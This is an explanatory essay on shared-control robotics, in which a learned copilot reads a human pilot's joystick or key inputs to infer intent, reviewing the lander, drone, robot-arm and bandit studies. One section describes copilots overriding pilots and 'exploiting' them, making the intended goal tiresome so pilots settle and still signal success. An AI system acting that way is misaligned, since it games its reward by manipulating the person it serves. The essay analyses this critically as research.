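# Learned policies that take a person's control inputs as observations: decoding intent or exploiting the person

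## How a person becomes part of a policy's sensor data

In shared control, which roboticists usually call shared autonomy, a person and an automated system together operate one machine, such as a wheelchair, a surgical robot or a drone. *Shared autonomy via deep reinforcement learning* (Reddy, 2018) traces the idea back to Ray Goertz's remote manipulator of 1949. *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (UCLA Samueli, 2025) describes a version meant for immobilised people, in which an AI system helps infer from brain signals what the wearer wants a cursor or robotic arm to do. In some shared-control systems, the automated system is a neural network that receives the person's joystick movements or key presses as one more sensor reading, and its designers train it only to earn reward. It is far from obvious how such a network will learn to use the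 person at the controls.

In the video game Lunar Lander, a person uses a main engine and two side thrusters to land a small craft at a spot marked by two flags, which the game moves at random each round. People playing alone tend to crash because the craft is hard to keep steady. In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) gave the player a helper that received eight numbers: the craft's position, velocity, angle and rate of turn, and whether each leg touched the ground. The helper can learn to keep the craft steady, but these numbers don't indicate where to land. The same team set up a real drone in a similar way, with a person who knew which object the camera should face and a helper that did not receive this information.

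Reddy and colleagues call the person the pilot and the helper the copilot, names that are still used. The pilot's intent is whatever the pilot wants from the task. In the game, a pair of coordinates would describe it completely. Reddy's other example is a drone pilot who is following a herd of animals and may decide mid-flight to stay with one that looks injured, a goal nobody could have written down beforehand. The copilot receives the control input, which is the raw action the pilot gives at one moment, rather than the intent itself.

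### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning methods train a system by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. The *state* is the situation at one moment. An *action* is what the system does next. The lander has six actions, because its steering can be left, right or off while its main engine is on or off. After each step, the system receives a *reward*, which is a single number. A *policy* is the rule that turns what the system observes into an action, or into a probability for each action. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

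Later rewards usually count for less. If γ is a number between 0 and 1, the total that training tries to raise is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at the start if it arrives after 15 steps, and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses these numbers to show how *discounting* encourages a system to reach its goal quickly. In shared control, discounting gives the policy a slight, constant incentive to finish sooner, whether or not the pilot is in a hurry.

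The *action value*, written Q(s, a), is the expected discounted total reward from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. A system with accurate action values needs no further plan because it can pick the action with the highest value at every step. Q-learning, the method Reddy and colleagues used, learns these values from experience. After each step, the algorithm adds the reward it just received to the discounted value of the best action in the new state, then moves the old estimate slightly towards that sum.

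Reddy and colleagues split the reward into two parts. The designers write the first as a formula, which for the lander penalises speed and tilt because almost any pilot would want to avoid them. The second part depends on what the pilot wanted. It may be as little as one button press at the end of a flight to signal success or failure. In the lander game, it is a large bonus for landing at the right place and a large penalty for crashing or leaving the screen. The pilot's intent therefore enters training through the reward, even though the copilot never observes that intent.

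### Intent as the hidden part of the state

In the simplest model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process (MDP), the system observes the whole state, but in practice it often cannot. For example, a robot whose camera shows a door may be in front of any of several doors in a building, and the right move depends on which door it is. Researchers call this kind of problem a *partially observable* Markov decision process (POMDP). The general remedy is to use the whole history of observations, or condense it into a *belief*, which is a probability for each state the world might be in.

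Shared control is a special case in which very little is hidden from the assistant. *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) defines a hidden-goal MDP, whose full state is a pair (s, g), where s is the visible situation and g is the person's goal. The goal stays fixed until the task ends and is the only thing the assistant cannot observe. In the paper's example, a person crosses a grid of rooms to fetch something, and the assistant opens doors along the way. Every step the person takes is evidence about where they are going.

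This model represents the person as a policy, a set of probabilities for each action given the situation and the goal. The policy need not be a good one. Once the modeller has fixed it, the person is no longer a separate decision-maker in the problem. If the assistant opens a door and the person walks somewhere with certain probabilities, the two events together make up one transition between states. The same reduction holds for assistance games, in which a person and an assistant share a reward that only the person knows at the outset. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that helping a fixed human policy in such a game is equivalent to a single-agent POMDP.

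Choosing the best assistance is hard even when the person's goal is the only thing hidden from the policy. Fern and Tadepalli prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete, even if actions have no random effects, so computer scientists expect no efficient general algorithm for it. But the proof relies on unusual cases in which the person's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until the very end, when it is too late to help. Real pilots mostly steer towards their goal, so their control inputs carry information about it early enough to be useful.

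### The joined observation

Reddy and colleagues' construction takes one line. If s is the reading from the environment's sensors and a_h is the pilot's control input, the copilot's observation is the two placed end to end:

s̃ = [s; a_h]

For the lander, the observation is the eight numbers followed by a code for the keys the pilot is pressing. The copilot treats those key presses as another sensor reading; in the authors' words, "the user is part of the external environment". The copilot is an *end-to-end policy*, a single trained network that maps observations and control inputs to actions, with no component dedicated to estimating intent. If a left key press means different things at different heights and angles, the network has to learn that from reward alone.

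That freedom is useful because a control input can be informative without being a good action. One of the team's simulated pilots (programs that stand in for a person) fires the side thruster that pushes towards the landing site, but ignores gravity and never uses the main engine. Executing its commands literally ends in a crash, but they still correctly indicate where the landing site is.

Because the copilot's problem is partially observable and earlier key presses are evidence too, the copilot should also have a memory. Reddy and colleagues accept this in principle, but they found that a network that responded only to the current observation worked better on their tasks.

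The system also needs an *arbitration rule*, which determines what the machine does when pilot and copilot disagree. A common one, which Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025) review in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, is a weighted average equal to (1 − α) times the person's command plus α times the machine's. The person has full control when α = 0 and none when α = 1.

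Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026) still use this construction in *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, where they train a copilot for a robot arm that threads nuts, meshes gears and inserts pegs. They write the full state as (s, g), let the copilot observe (s, a_h), and do not explicitly estimate g. Their arbitration rule adds a scaled correction to the pilot's command instead of averaging two commands. They trained the copilot in simulation with a simulated pilot that looked up similar moments in recordings of human control totaling less than five minutes.

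Each entry in Reddy and colleagues' training data holds an observation, the action carried out, the reward, and the next observation. Because the observations include the pilot's input, the next observation contains the pilot's next key press. If the copilot's action surprises the pilot, who then lets go of the controls or changes course, the data record this in the same way as they record the effect of thrust on the craft's speed. Q-learning does not distinguish the effects an action has through the engine from those it has through the pilot's reactions.

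### Inferring the goal by Bayes' rule

The older approach keeps the person separate. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, assume that the system already has three things: a model of how the machine moves, a list of possible goals, and a model of what a person would do at the controls for each goal on the list. Given these, Bayes' rule turns control inputs into a belief. The probability of a goal is proportional to how likely it was beforehand, multiplied by how likely each input so far would be from a person who had that goal:

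P(g | inputs) ∝ P(g) × P(a_h at step 1 | s, g) × P(a_h at step 2 | s, g) × …

The usual model of the person assumes that people act roughly sensibly and make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2026) makes the likelihood of an input proportional to exp(−β × cost), where β measures how reliable the person is. The cost is 0.7 times the angle (in radians) between the input and the direct line to the goal, plus 0.3 times the error in how hard the person pushes. Suppose β is 1 and two equally distant goals, A and B, start out equally likely. The person pushes straight towards A with the right force, and B lies at a right angle to the push. The cost is 0 if the goal is A and about 1.1 if it is B, so the push is about three times as likely if the goal is A. The probability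 of A therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and a second such push raises it to 0.9.

The system then has to act on its belief about the person's goal. Javdani and colleagues compute each action's expected cost under every goal, weight it by that goal's probability, and choose an action with a low total. The system can therefore help before it has identified the goal. For example, if two cups stand side by side in front of a robot hand, the hand can move forward whichever cup the person wants.

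They also had to guard against a feedback loop. Suppose the system guesses that the person wants cup A and moves the hand towards it. A predictor that uses only the hand's path will count that motion as evidence for A, which reinforces the original guess. They therefore count only the person's inputs as evidence. The motion could still change those inputs, so the method assumes that the user does not change their goal or their actions because of the assistance, as Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) state in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*.

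It seems to me a mistake to treat either approach as simply the better one.

Bayesian inference yields a belief that an engineer can inspect. When Reddy and colleagues gave their copilot a known list of goals and a roughly correct model of a simulated pilot, it performed better with explicit inference than with the raw key presses. But a goal missing from the list can never gain any probability, and the belief will be misleading if the pilot errs systematically and the model allows only for random errors. The end-to-end copilot needs none of the three assumptions, but it has no belief to inspect, and nothing in its training rules out a pilot who reacts to it. Many other systems fall between these two approaches. Farhadi and colleagues' 2026 system keeps the Bayesian belief and trains it jointly with the policy, while *SAPS* (2026) blends a person's commands with those of a large pretrained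 robot policy.

### What the copilot may learn to do with the pilot

Reward alone can push a copilot towards four kinds of behaviour. *Decoding* is using the control input to follow the pilot's intent. *Ignoring* is doing the same thing, or nothing, in a given situation whatever the control input. *Overriding* is receiving a usable control input but taking a different action that defeats the pilot's intent. *Shaping* is acting to change what the pilot later does, wants or reports.

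An executed action can differ from the key press without being an override. If the pilot hits the wrong key and the copilot still flies where the pilot meant to go, the copilot has decoded the pilot's intent well. Ignoring and overriding can also overlap. A copilot that always flies left ignores the pilot on every flight, and it also overrides the pilot on flights where the pilot deliberately steers right.

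Much of the shaping of a person's behaviour is harmless, or is the purpose of the system. A driving instructor with dual controls shapes the pupil. *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching* (2025) proposes using shared control to coach learners and to estimate which parts of a task they would gain most from practising. Javdani and colleagues' 2017 review covers robots that exaggerate their movements so that people can tell where they are heading, and an autonomous car that plans its motion around how other drivers will respond, partly to learn what sort of drivers they are.

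*Exploitation* is the narrower case in which shaping raises the copilot's reward while serving the pilot's own intent worse. For example, a copilot might make the far landing site so tiresome to reach that pilots land at the near one and press the success button anyway. The copilot's reward goes up, but the pilots do not land where they intended. The same review describes robots that steer people towards goals with a higher reward. Whether that is help or exploitation depends on whether the reward reflects what those people wanted.

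### Two landing pads

A simplified version of the lander is enough to work through these outcomes with numbers. There are two landing pads, left and right, and on each flight the pilot is equally likely to want either one. The copilot observes the craft's position and the pilot's key presses, but not which pad the pilot wants. Each key press independently points to the wanted pad with probability 0.8 and to the other with probability 0.2. The reward is 1 for landing on the wanted pad and 0 for landing on the other.

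## When task reward teaches a policy to decode intent

In this game, a copilot that ignores the key presses has to guess which pad the pilot wants, and it lands on the right one half the time. If it flies to whichever pad the latest press points to, it succeeds on 80% of flights. It doesn't have to be programmed to know that a left press means the left pad. After a left press, flying left gives an average reward of 0.8 and flying right gives 0.2, so once the copilot has tried both, its action values favour left. A pilot who had the controls backwards and pointed to the wrong pad 80% of the time would help just as much, because the copilot would learn to fly the opposite way.

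### The premises of the argument

Reddy and colleagues expected the same thing to happen in real shared control. A copilot trained on task reward should learn to decode intent because decoding earns more. That conclusion needs four premises:

- The reward depends on what the pilot wants.
- The copilot cannot read what the pilot wants from the environment.
- The control input carries information about what the pilot wants.
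- Training is good enough to find the connection between the input and the reward.

When all four premises hold, the best policy that uses the input earns more reward than the best policy that ignores it, and training pushes the policy towards using the input. In the two-pad game the difference is 0.3 per flight, assuming the pilot presses keys the same way whatever the copilot does. Some failures of these premises are hard to notice because the copilot still looks helpful.

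Suppose the copilot earned a reward of 1 for landing upright on either pad. A left key press would then not help predict the reward, so the copilot could learn to land well without learning what the keys mean. Pilots would still crash less with its help. Parts of real reward functions work this way. The lander's penalties for speed and tilt are the same wherever the pilot wants to land, so a copilot can avoid them without decoding the pilot's intent.

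If the position of the flags were among the sensor readings, the copilot could fly to them without a pilot. Even partial information about the goal can teach the copilot to ignore the pilot's input. Suppose pilots want the left pad on 90% of flights. Flying left every time then succeeds on 90% of flights, while following a single press succeeds on only 80%. Even after a press to the right, there is a 69% chance that the pilot wants the left pad. A copilot trained with these pilots will learn to ignore single presses. Its average success rate will be high, but every pilot who wants the right pad will land on the left one.

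If the pilot presses keys at random, the copilot stays at 0.5 however long it trains. People steer by watching what their last command did, and Reddy and colleagues warn that consistently ignoring a pilot can make the pilot's input worse. Early in training, before the copilot has learned what the keys mean, it could therefore degrade the input it needs to learn from.

Training can also stall before it finds a better policy that exists. In their robot-arm experiments, Sha and colleagues trained one copilot with a neural network that imitated recordings of human control, and another with the simulated pilot that looks up similar moments in the recordings. They tested each copilot with the pilot it had trained with and scored its progress in threading a nut from 0 to 1. The copilot with the imitating pilot scored 0.00, and the one with the look-up pilot scored 0.81. They attribute the failure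 to training that settled too early on behaviour that earned only the general part of the reward, which includes terms for keeping the gripper upright and aligned. Nut threading has a single goal, so there was little intent to decode. But a copilot whose only reason to use the keys is a rare bonus for success could get stuck in the same way, and in Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft experiments the standard algorithm PPO failed to produce a useful assistant.

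### What a memory adds

A second key press does not raise the success rate in the two-pad game. Two presses agree on 68% of flights, and the pad they agree on is then the right one 94% of the time. On the other 32% they cancel out, and the copilot is back to a coin toss. The average is

0.68 × 0.94 + 0.32 × 0.5 ≈ 0.8

which is what one press gives. With three presses there is always a majority, and the majority is right with probability

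0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

The copilot needs some record of earlier presses to take a majority vote. This record is more useful when most pilots want the same thing. If 90% of pilots want the left pad, one press to the right should not change the copilot's course, but after two in a row there is a 64% chance that the pilot wants the right pad. A copilot that remembers both presses can therefore help some pilots whose presses a memoryless copilot has to ignore.

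Reddy and colleagues do not explain why a network without memory nevertheless worked better on their tasks. One possible reason is that the craft's position reflects the earlier presses. If each press moves the craft one step in the direction pressed, then after three presses the craft is on the side that most of them pointed to. A copilot that responds only to the current position can land on the nearer pad and score 0.896.

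Successive presses in the real game are also far from independent. One of the team's simulated pilots repeats its previous action with probability 0.85 at each step, so it holds each action for an average of about seven steps, or an eighth of a second. A memory of the last few steps would mostly contain copies of the same press. A network with memory also has to learn more from the same few hundred flights.

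### Learning while a person flies

Reddy and colleagues had to run Q-learning with someone at the controls. Their network is small, with two hidden layers of 64 units. During a flight, the copilot acts and the program stores every step. When the flight ends, the program draws random batches from the store and, for each stored step, computes a target:

target = r + γ Q̂(s̃′, a′)

Here r is the reward for the step, s̃′ is the next observation, and a′ is the action with the highest estimated value there under the current network. Q̂ is an older copy of the network. The program replaces this copy only at intervals, so the targets don't shift with every update. Selecting the action with one network and evaluating it with the other makes overestimates less likely. The program then adjusts the current network to reduce the squared difference between its estimate and the target. Standard deep Q-learning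 updates the network after every step, but this can make the controls lag, so the team saved the updates for the end of each flight.

Q-learning also suited the team because it is *off-policy*, meaning that it can learn the value of the best action even when the system takes a different one. The team could therefore have the system carry out the pilot's choice and still learn from the result. In a plain-language account of the work, Reddy notes that popular on-policy methods, which learn from the actions their own policy chooses, give no guarantee about how often the copilot will ignore the pilot.

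### The tolerance rule

A copilot that always took the action with the highest value would often contradict the pilot over trifles. Reddy and colleagues instead execute the acceptable action closest to the pilot's input. To decide what is acceptable, they first subtract the value of the worst available action from every action's value:

Q′(s̃, a) = Q(s̃, a) − min Q(s̃, ·)

If a* is the best action, an action a is acceptable when

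Q′(s̃, a) ≥ (1 − α) Q′(s̃, a*)

The tolerance α is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers or the pilot can set. At α = 0 only the best action is acceptable, and at α = 1 every action is, so the machine does whatever the pilot commands. This is the reverse of the α in the weighted average described earlier, where 1 gives the machine full control. The closeness of two actions is the number of parts that match. For the lander, "left, engine on" and "left, engine off" match in one part out of two.

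Suppose the best action has a value of 10, the worst has −10, and α is 0.6. Subtracting the worst value from both gives 20 and 0, so the cut-off is (1 − 0.6) × 20 = 8, or −2 on the original scale. If the pilot presses left with the engine off and that action has a value of 1, the copilot executes it, although a better one exists. If its value is −6, the copilot chooses the acceptable action that keeps as much of the command as possible, perhaps left with the engine on.

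The subtraction matters when all the values are negative. Without it, a best value of −10 would give a cut-off of 0.4 × −10 = −4, and even the best action would fall below that.

The rule lets most of the pilot's commands take effect, so the pilot can see what they do. It also helps at the start of training. If α is large enough and the pilot is fairly good, the copilot begins by correcting the pilot's flying, and according to Reddy the team performs at least as well as the pilot would alone.

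But the rule makes decoding harder to detect. When α is above 0, a key press can affect the engines in two ways: it enters the network as part of the observation, and it determines which acceptable action the rule picks. A network that had learned only to avoid crashes, and made no use of the keys, would give low values to dangerous actions. The rule would let the pilot's other commands through, and the pilot would steer to the flags. This team could easily outperform both the pilot alone and the copilot alone without any decoding. When α = 0, the pilot's input can affect the engines only through the learned action values.

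### The simulated pilots

Reddy and colleagues built their simulated pilots by first training a good one that received the coordinates of the landing site. The slow pilot is this same pilot with a 0.85 chance of repeating its last action. The error-prone pilot takes random actions 30% of the time. The signalling pilot ignores gravity and uses only the side thrusters. They tested the copilot alone by pairing it with a pilot that never does anything. Each result with a copilot averages ten training runs.

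| Simulated pilot | Success without copilot | Crashes without copilot | Success with copilot | Crashes with copilot | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (copilot alone) | – | – | 3% | 16% | 0 |
| Signalling | 0% | 100% | 6% | 65% | 0.2 |
| Slow | 15% | 75% | 29% | 19% | 0.8 |
| Error-prone | 15% | 70% | 24% | 16% | 0.5 |
| Good | 72% | 3% | – | – | – |

With the copilot, the slow pilot's crash rate fell by 56 percentage points, but its success rate rose by only 14. Most of the flights that no longer crashed still did not end at the flags. The copilot seems to have stabilised the flights more than it decoded the pilot's intent. In a test with mismatched pilots, a copilot trained with no pilot helped the slow pilot about as much as one trained with that pilot. A copilot that decoded the slow pilot's intent perfectly should have brought its success rate much closer to the good pilot's 72%.

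The signalling pilot is a better test because its commands are useful only as information. At first the copilot made little use of them, and the team succeeded on 6% of flights. The researchers then reshaped the reward to improve this pilot's results and tried different values of α. The signalling pilot did best at α = 0, while the slow and error-prone pilots did best near 0.5. This result is the strongest sign of decoding in the simulations, because at α = 0 information about the flags' location can reach the engines only through the network.

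The advantage of explicit inference over raw key presses came from flights with the slow pilot. The team also trained a separate network with a memory to predict the landing site from the pilot's earlier flights. This network beat raw key presses too, though by less than Bayesian inference did, and both margins depended on α. So the end-to-end copilot was decoding less than it could have. Part of the gap may come from memory, because both inference methods combine evidence from the whole flight, while the end-to-end copilot had only the latest key press.

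### Twelve people in the game and four with a drone

Reddy and colleagues recruited twelve participants, with an average age of 24, for the main study with people. After 20 practice rounds, each participant played 30 rounds with the copilot and 30 without, in varying order so that practice would not favour either. The standard game was too hard for people, so the researchers made the craft's legs sturdier. They first trained the copilot without a pilot, then refined it on data from the participants. They set α to 0.6 when the person was pressing a key and to 0 otherwise, and added a key for deliberately doing nothing.

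Every participant landed at the flags more often and crashed less often with the copilot, and both differences were significant overall (p < 0.0001). The team of person and copilot also succeeded more often than the copilot alone, but it crashed more often too. Without a pilot, the copilot has no particular destination and can avoid crashing by staying in the air. Participants found the copilot most useful for preventing crashes. They also found it somewhat inconsistent, and too aggressive in steadying the craft, which slowed the descent. The researchers' measurements are consistent with these reports. The teams switched between actions faster than people could alone, which helped to stabilise the flight.

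Four people took part in the drone study. In each 30-second flight, the person had to land the drone on a small pad with its camera facing one of four objects: a red chair, a grey chair, a stack of white foam boards or a door. The person saw only the view from the drone's camera, which made the pad hard to find. The copilot received the pad's position relative to the drone, but not the choice of object. An experimenter judged the camera's direction and pressed a button at the end to signal success. Each participant flew 20 times with the copilot and 20 times without.

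Teams again succeeded more often and crashed less often than people alone, and they again both succeeded and crashed more often than the copilot alone. The researchers call this evidence mainly anecdotal because the study had only four participants.

It is also weak evidence that the copilot decoded anything. The researchers set α to 1 while the person was pressing a key and to 0 otherwise, so the drone did exactly what the person commanded, and the copilot flew only when the person let go. A person could turn the camera to the red chair and release the keys, leaving the copilot only to reach the pad without turning the drone. The copilot's sensor readings included the drone's heading, so the copilot could succeed without learning what any key meant.

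### Tests that can separate decoding from stabilising

A copilot-only baseline shows whether the pilot contributes anything. Researchers can also give a trained copilot the key presses from a different flight, changing nothing else. In the two-pad game, a copilot that decodes intent would drop from 0.8 to 0.5, while one that only keeps the craft steady would do as well as before. Researchers can also keep the scene the same and change the pilot's goal, in which case a copilot that decodes intent should go somewhere else.

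Reddy and colleagues ran only the copilot-only baseline. It shows that most successes required the pilot's input, but the tolerance rule could account for this by passing that input along. The rule also complicates a shuffling test, because almost any team would do worse if the rule received the wrong presses too. A sharper test would shuffle only the copy of the input that enters the network and leave the rule's copy unchanged.

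In *NI-ACT*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a particularly clean test of a changed intent. Their simulated robot arm has to pick up one of three coloured cubes. The only indication of which cube comes from recordings of brain activity in monkeys reaching in various directions. An encoder, which stays fixed while the robot policy trains, turns about a second of this activity into 128 numbers. The policy receives those numbers along with images from two cameras and the arm's joint positions.

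To keep the images from revealing the target, the team demonstrated each of 69 cube arrangements three times, once with each cube as the target, for a total of 207 demonstrations. Otherwise, the policy might have learned regularities in the scene, such as a tendency of demonstrators to reach for the nearest object, and succeeded while making little use of the intent signal.

With the correct brain recording, the arm went to the intended cube in all 30 test scenes and lifted it in 27. The researchers then replaced the recording with one for a different direction and kept the scene and the policy the same. The arm never lifted the original target. In 14 scenes, the new direction pointed at empty table, so they could not test whether the arm would switch cubes. In the other 16, the arm lifted the cube in the new direction 13 times and lifted nothing 3 times.

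This policy learned by imitating demonstrations, so the result does not show that task reward leads to decoding. The team also paired old recordings with the scenes, so no person or animal was controlling the arm. The method does carry over to shared control, including the separate scores for choosing the right cube and for lifting it. When the researchers replaced the 128 numbers with just a label for the direction, the policy still chose correctly in all 30 scenes but lifted the cube in only 21. A single success rate, like those for the lander, would have made the failed lifts look like worse decoding.

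The same experiments show that two copilots that receive the same information can differ considerably in how well they learn to connect it to reward. In a larger set of 102 scenes, the arm succeeded 69% of the time when the label entered the network alongside the joint positions, but only 54% of the time when the same label entered as a separate item.

### ARAS and other recent copilots

Rabiee, Ghafoori and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multimodal AI Algorithms for Amplifying Limited User Input*, built a copilot called ARAS for people who can give only very simple commands. The pilot can steer a robot arm left or right, or do nothing. The arm has to pick up one of three mugs and put it in one of three bins. The copilot supplies the other actions this requires, which are moving forward and back, grasping and releasing.

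ARAS is only partly end-to-end. A separate module applies Bayes' rule to the last four steps to estimate which mug or bin the person wants. If the most likely goal's probability is at least 0.8, the system removes everything but that goal and the gripper from the camera image before passing it to the policy. Below 0.8, it removes all goals from the image and relies on the person's commands. The policy is a Q-learning network trained with simulated pilots for 50,000 rounds.

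The reward has three parts:

- Progress gives more reward the closer the gripper is to the goal that the system has inferred.
- Alignment gives 1 whenever the robot's action is the same as the pilot's command.
- Completion gives 1 for finishing the task and −1 for failing it.

Only the completion part is a task reward in the sense the argument for decoding requires. The progress part measures movement toward the goal the system has guessed, so the copilot earns reward for approaching the wrong mug as long as the guess is wrong. The alignment part rewards the copilot for following the pilot whatever the outcome, so if ARAS does follow the pilot, this part of the reward may be the reason.

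For comparison, Rabiee and colleagues trained a plain Q-learning network on unprocessed images and the pilot's commands. It has no module for inferring goals, which makes it the closer relative of the lander copilot. They also tested the hindsight optimisation method of Javdani and colleagues. In some of the simulations, the pilot switched to a different mug or bin three to five seconds into a phase. These are the success rates:

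| When the goal changed | Hindsight optimisation | Plain Q-learning network | ARAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 85.8% | 88.4% | 99.8% |
| During pick-up | 65.8% | 95.4% | 96.6% |
| During drop-off | 84.8% | 89.4% | 99.4% |
| During both | 69.4% | 95.8% | 97.8% |

Changing the goal in the middle of a round comes close to testing a change of intent in the same scene, and both learned policies passed. How much this proves depends on what counted as success. If the robot had to deliver the intended mug to the intended bin, a policy that ignored the commands would succeed about one time in nine, so the plain network must have been decoding intent. But the paper describes failure as a bad grasp or a drop outside "the designated bin", so it is unclear whether cleanly delivering the wrong mug would count as a failure.

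A better indication is the time the robot spent moving away from the pilot's current goal. For the plain network, this was 5.4 seconds of a 35.6-second round when the goal stayed the same, and 5.0 of 38.7 seconds when it changed twice. It would be hard to keep this time so low without using the pilot's commands. Oddly, the plain network's success rate was also about seven points higher when the goal changed during pick-up than when it never changed. The paper doesn't explain this gap, which suggests caution about differences of a few points anywhere in the table.

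The team also removed each part of the reward in turn. Without the alignment part, the copilot accumulated less reward, which the team takes as a sign that this part is crucial for following the pilot. But the total might have dropped simply because the copilot could no longer earn that part of the reward. The number of steps per round is more informative, and the copilot trained with the full reward needed the fewest.

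Twenty-three people without disabilities then used a real arm, with 30 trials in each of three modes. They succeeded in 86.5% of trials when they controlled every movement themselves and in 92.9% with ARAS. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.086), although ARAS was significantly faster and needed fewer key presses. The third mode had a success rate of 95.6%. Participants believed it was fully autonomous, but a hidden professional operated the arm after hearing each participant say what they wanted. This mode therefore could not substitute for a copilot-only baseline, and the team did not test shuffled commands.

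The brain-signal copilot from UCLA produced larger gains. According to the review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, healthy participants reached targets at 2.1 times their usual rate with the copilot, and a paralysed participant at 3.9 times. The paralysed participant also completed 93% of trials of a robot-arm task that had been impossible without help. These results are limited as evidence of decoding in the same way as the lander results, because a copilot can improve performance by cleaning up a noisy signal.

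Of the recent systems, Sha and colleagues' copilot is closest to the lander design. Its reward combines general terms with a bonus for success. Twelve novices tried it on meshing gears and inserting pegs, and four experienced operators tried it on threading nuts. It improved success in nut threading by up to 30%, mostly by keeping the nut aligned and strengthening the operator's turns. But each task had only one goal, and the copilot received the objects' positions. It could get nearly everything it needed from the scene, so the gains probably came from correcting the operators' inputs. In the peg task, the copilot learned to hold the gripper steady above the peg and let the operator decide when to grasp, which was one of the few things it could learn only from the operator.

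## What a person's controls reveal, and to whom

A copilot in the two-pad game can land on the wrong pad because the pilot hit the wrong key, or because the pilot hit the right key and the copilot misread it. The success rate alone doesn't show which happened. If pilots hit the wrong key on 20% of presses, a copilot that sees only one press can't choose the right pad more than 80% of the time, however it is trained. Misreadings are easier to fix because the information reached the copilot, and more flights with that pilot could teach it what the keys mean.

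### How much information a key press carries

*Mutual information* measures how far observing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

H(X), the entropy of X, is the uncertainty about X before anyone observes Y. H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Both are measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

Before a flight, the copilot's uncertainty about which pad the person wants is 1 bit. After one press, the copilot can assign 80% probability to one pad, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so the press carried 0.28 bits. Three presses together carry 0.59 bits, less than three times 0.28, because their information partly overlaps.

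### A person who is still finding out what they want

The pilots described so far knew what they wanted from the start. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, studied people who have yet to find out, such as someone trying different arrangements of a desk with a robot's help. Their model extends the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a player repeatedly picks one of N options with unknown average rewards. Each round has three steps:

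1. The person requests an option, using their memory of every option tried so far and the reward it gave.
2. The copilot sees the request and picks an option, which may be a different one. It knows all past requests and its own past choices, but it never sees a reward.
3. The person sees which option the copilot picked and what reward it gave.

The measure of failure is *regret*, the difference between the average reward of the best option and that of the option the copilot picked, summed over all rounds.

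In this model, if a person already knows the best option and requests it more often than any other, the copilot can simply pick whatever they have requested most, and its total regret stays finite however long the game lasts. The same rule can fail badly with someone who is still learning which option is best. Suppose one option always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 1 on 80% of tries and 0 otherwise. The person tries the uncertain option once, gets 0, and requests the safe one from then on. The copilot then keeps picking the safe option, so neither of them ever discovers that the uncertain one is better on average.

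Chan and colleagues prove that a copilot can avoid this trap if the person most often requests whichever option has given the best rewards so far. The copilot follows the most frequent request but never stops trying every option, though the rate of these trials falls towards zero. The person's impressions of the options become accurate, so they request the best one most often, and the share of rounds that the copilot spends on inferior options also falls towards zero.

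### The least a person must convey

However clever the copilot is, the requests have to contain enough information. Let f(t) be an upper limit on the probability that the copilot picks an inferior option in round t. If each option is equally likely to be the best, the requests up to that round must carry at least

(1 − f(t)) log N − 1

bits about which option is best, with the logarithm taken to base 2. For four options, log N is 2. A copilot that errs in at most 10% of cases therefore needs at least 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 bits.

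The proof bounds the uncertainty that a successful copilot can have left. The copilot starts with log N bits of uncertainty. After it reads the requests, at most 1 bit can remain about whether its choice is right. If the choice is wrong, which happens with probability at most f(t), there may also be uncertainty about which of the other options is best. The requests must have removed the rest of the initial uncertainty.

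The bound is loose because it allows a full bit for the first of these doubts. A 10% chance of error amounts to only 0.47 bits of uncertainty, and using that figure raises the minimum for four options to 1.37 bits. For two options, the simple bound is never above zero, so it rules nothing out. Under the exact version, keeping errors to 20% of flights in the two-pad game requires at least 0.28 bits, the amount one press carries.

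The copilot can't learn more about the best option from a person's requests than the person has observed, and it decides which options the person observes. If the copilot never tries an option, the person can't make an informed request about it.

### A poor strategy that is easy to help

*Win-stay, lose-shift* is a simple strategy in which the player repeats the last option if it gave a reward and otherwise switches to another at random. Used alone, it never settles on one option. If one option gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, the player leaves the better one whenever it gives no reward and chooses the worse one in a fifth of all rounds, however long the game lasts.

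With a copilot, the same habit reveals every reward. If the copilot picked option 3 in the last round, the person requests option 3 again if it gave a reward and requests something else if it didn't. The copilot can therefore reconstruct the full record of rewards and use the best known method for choosing among the options, without having to grant any of the requests. Chan and colleagues prove that, when rewards are 0 or 1, such a team can match the lowest regret possible for a player who sees the rewards directly.

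They tested this with simulated people and a recurrent neural network as the copilot. Each game had four options and 50 rounds. In every round, the network received the person's latest request and its own previous choice. It trained on reward from the simulation but had no access to reward in the test games. Simulated people using win-stay, lose-shift had an average regret of about 7 alone and 3.5 with the copilot. The best strategy without a copilot had an average regret of 3.2.

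The researchers also measured how much each strategy's first five requests revealed about the best option. They included versions of some strategies with more or less randomness. Strategies that revealed more tended to have lower regret with a copilot (correlation −0.82). Less random strategies were generally easier to help, even when more randomness would have been useful to a person playing alone.

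These gains depended on training the copilot with the right kind of learner. The table shows how much a copilot changed total reward over 50 rounds. For scale, someone who knew the best option from the start would earn 40 on average.

| The person's strategy | Copilot trained with the same strategy | Copilot trained with a greedy learner | Copilot trained with someone who knows the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
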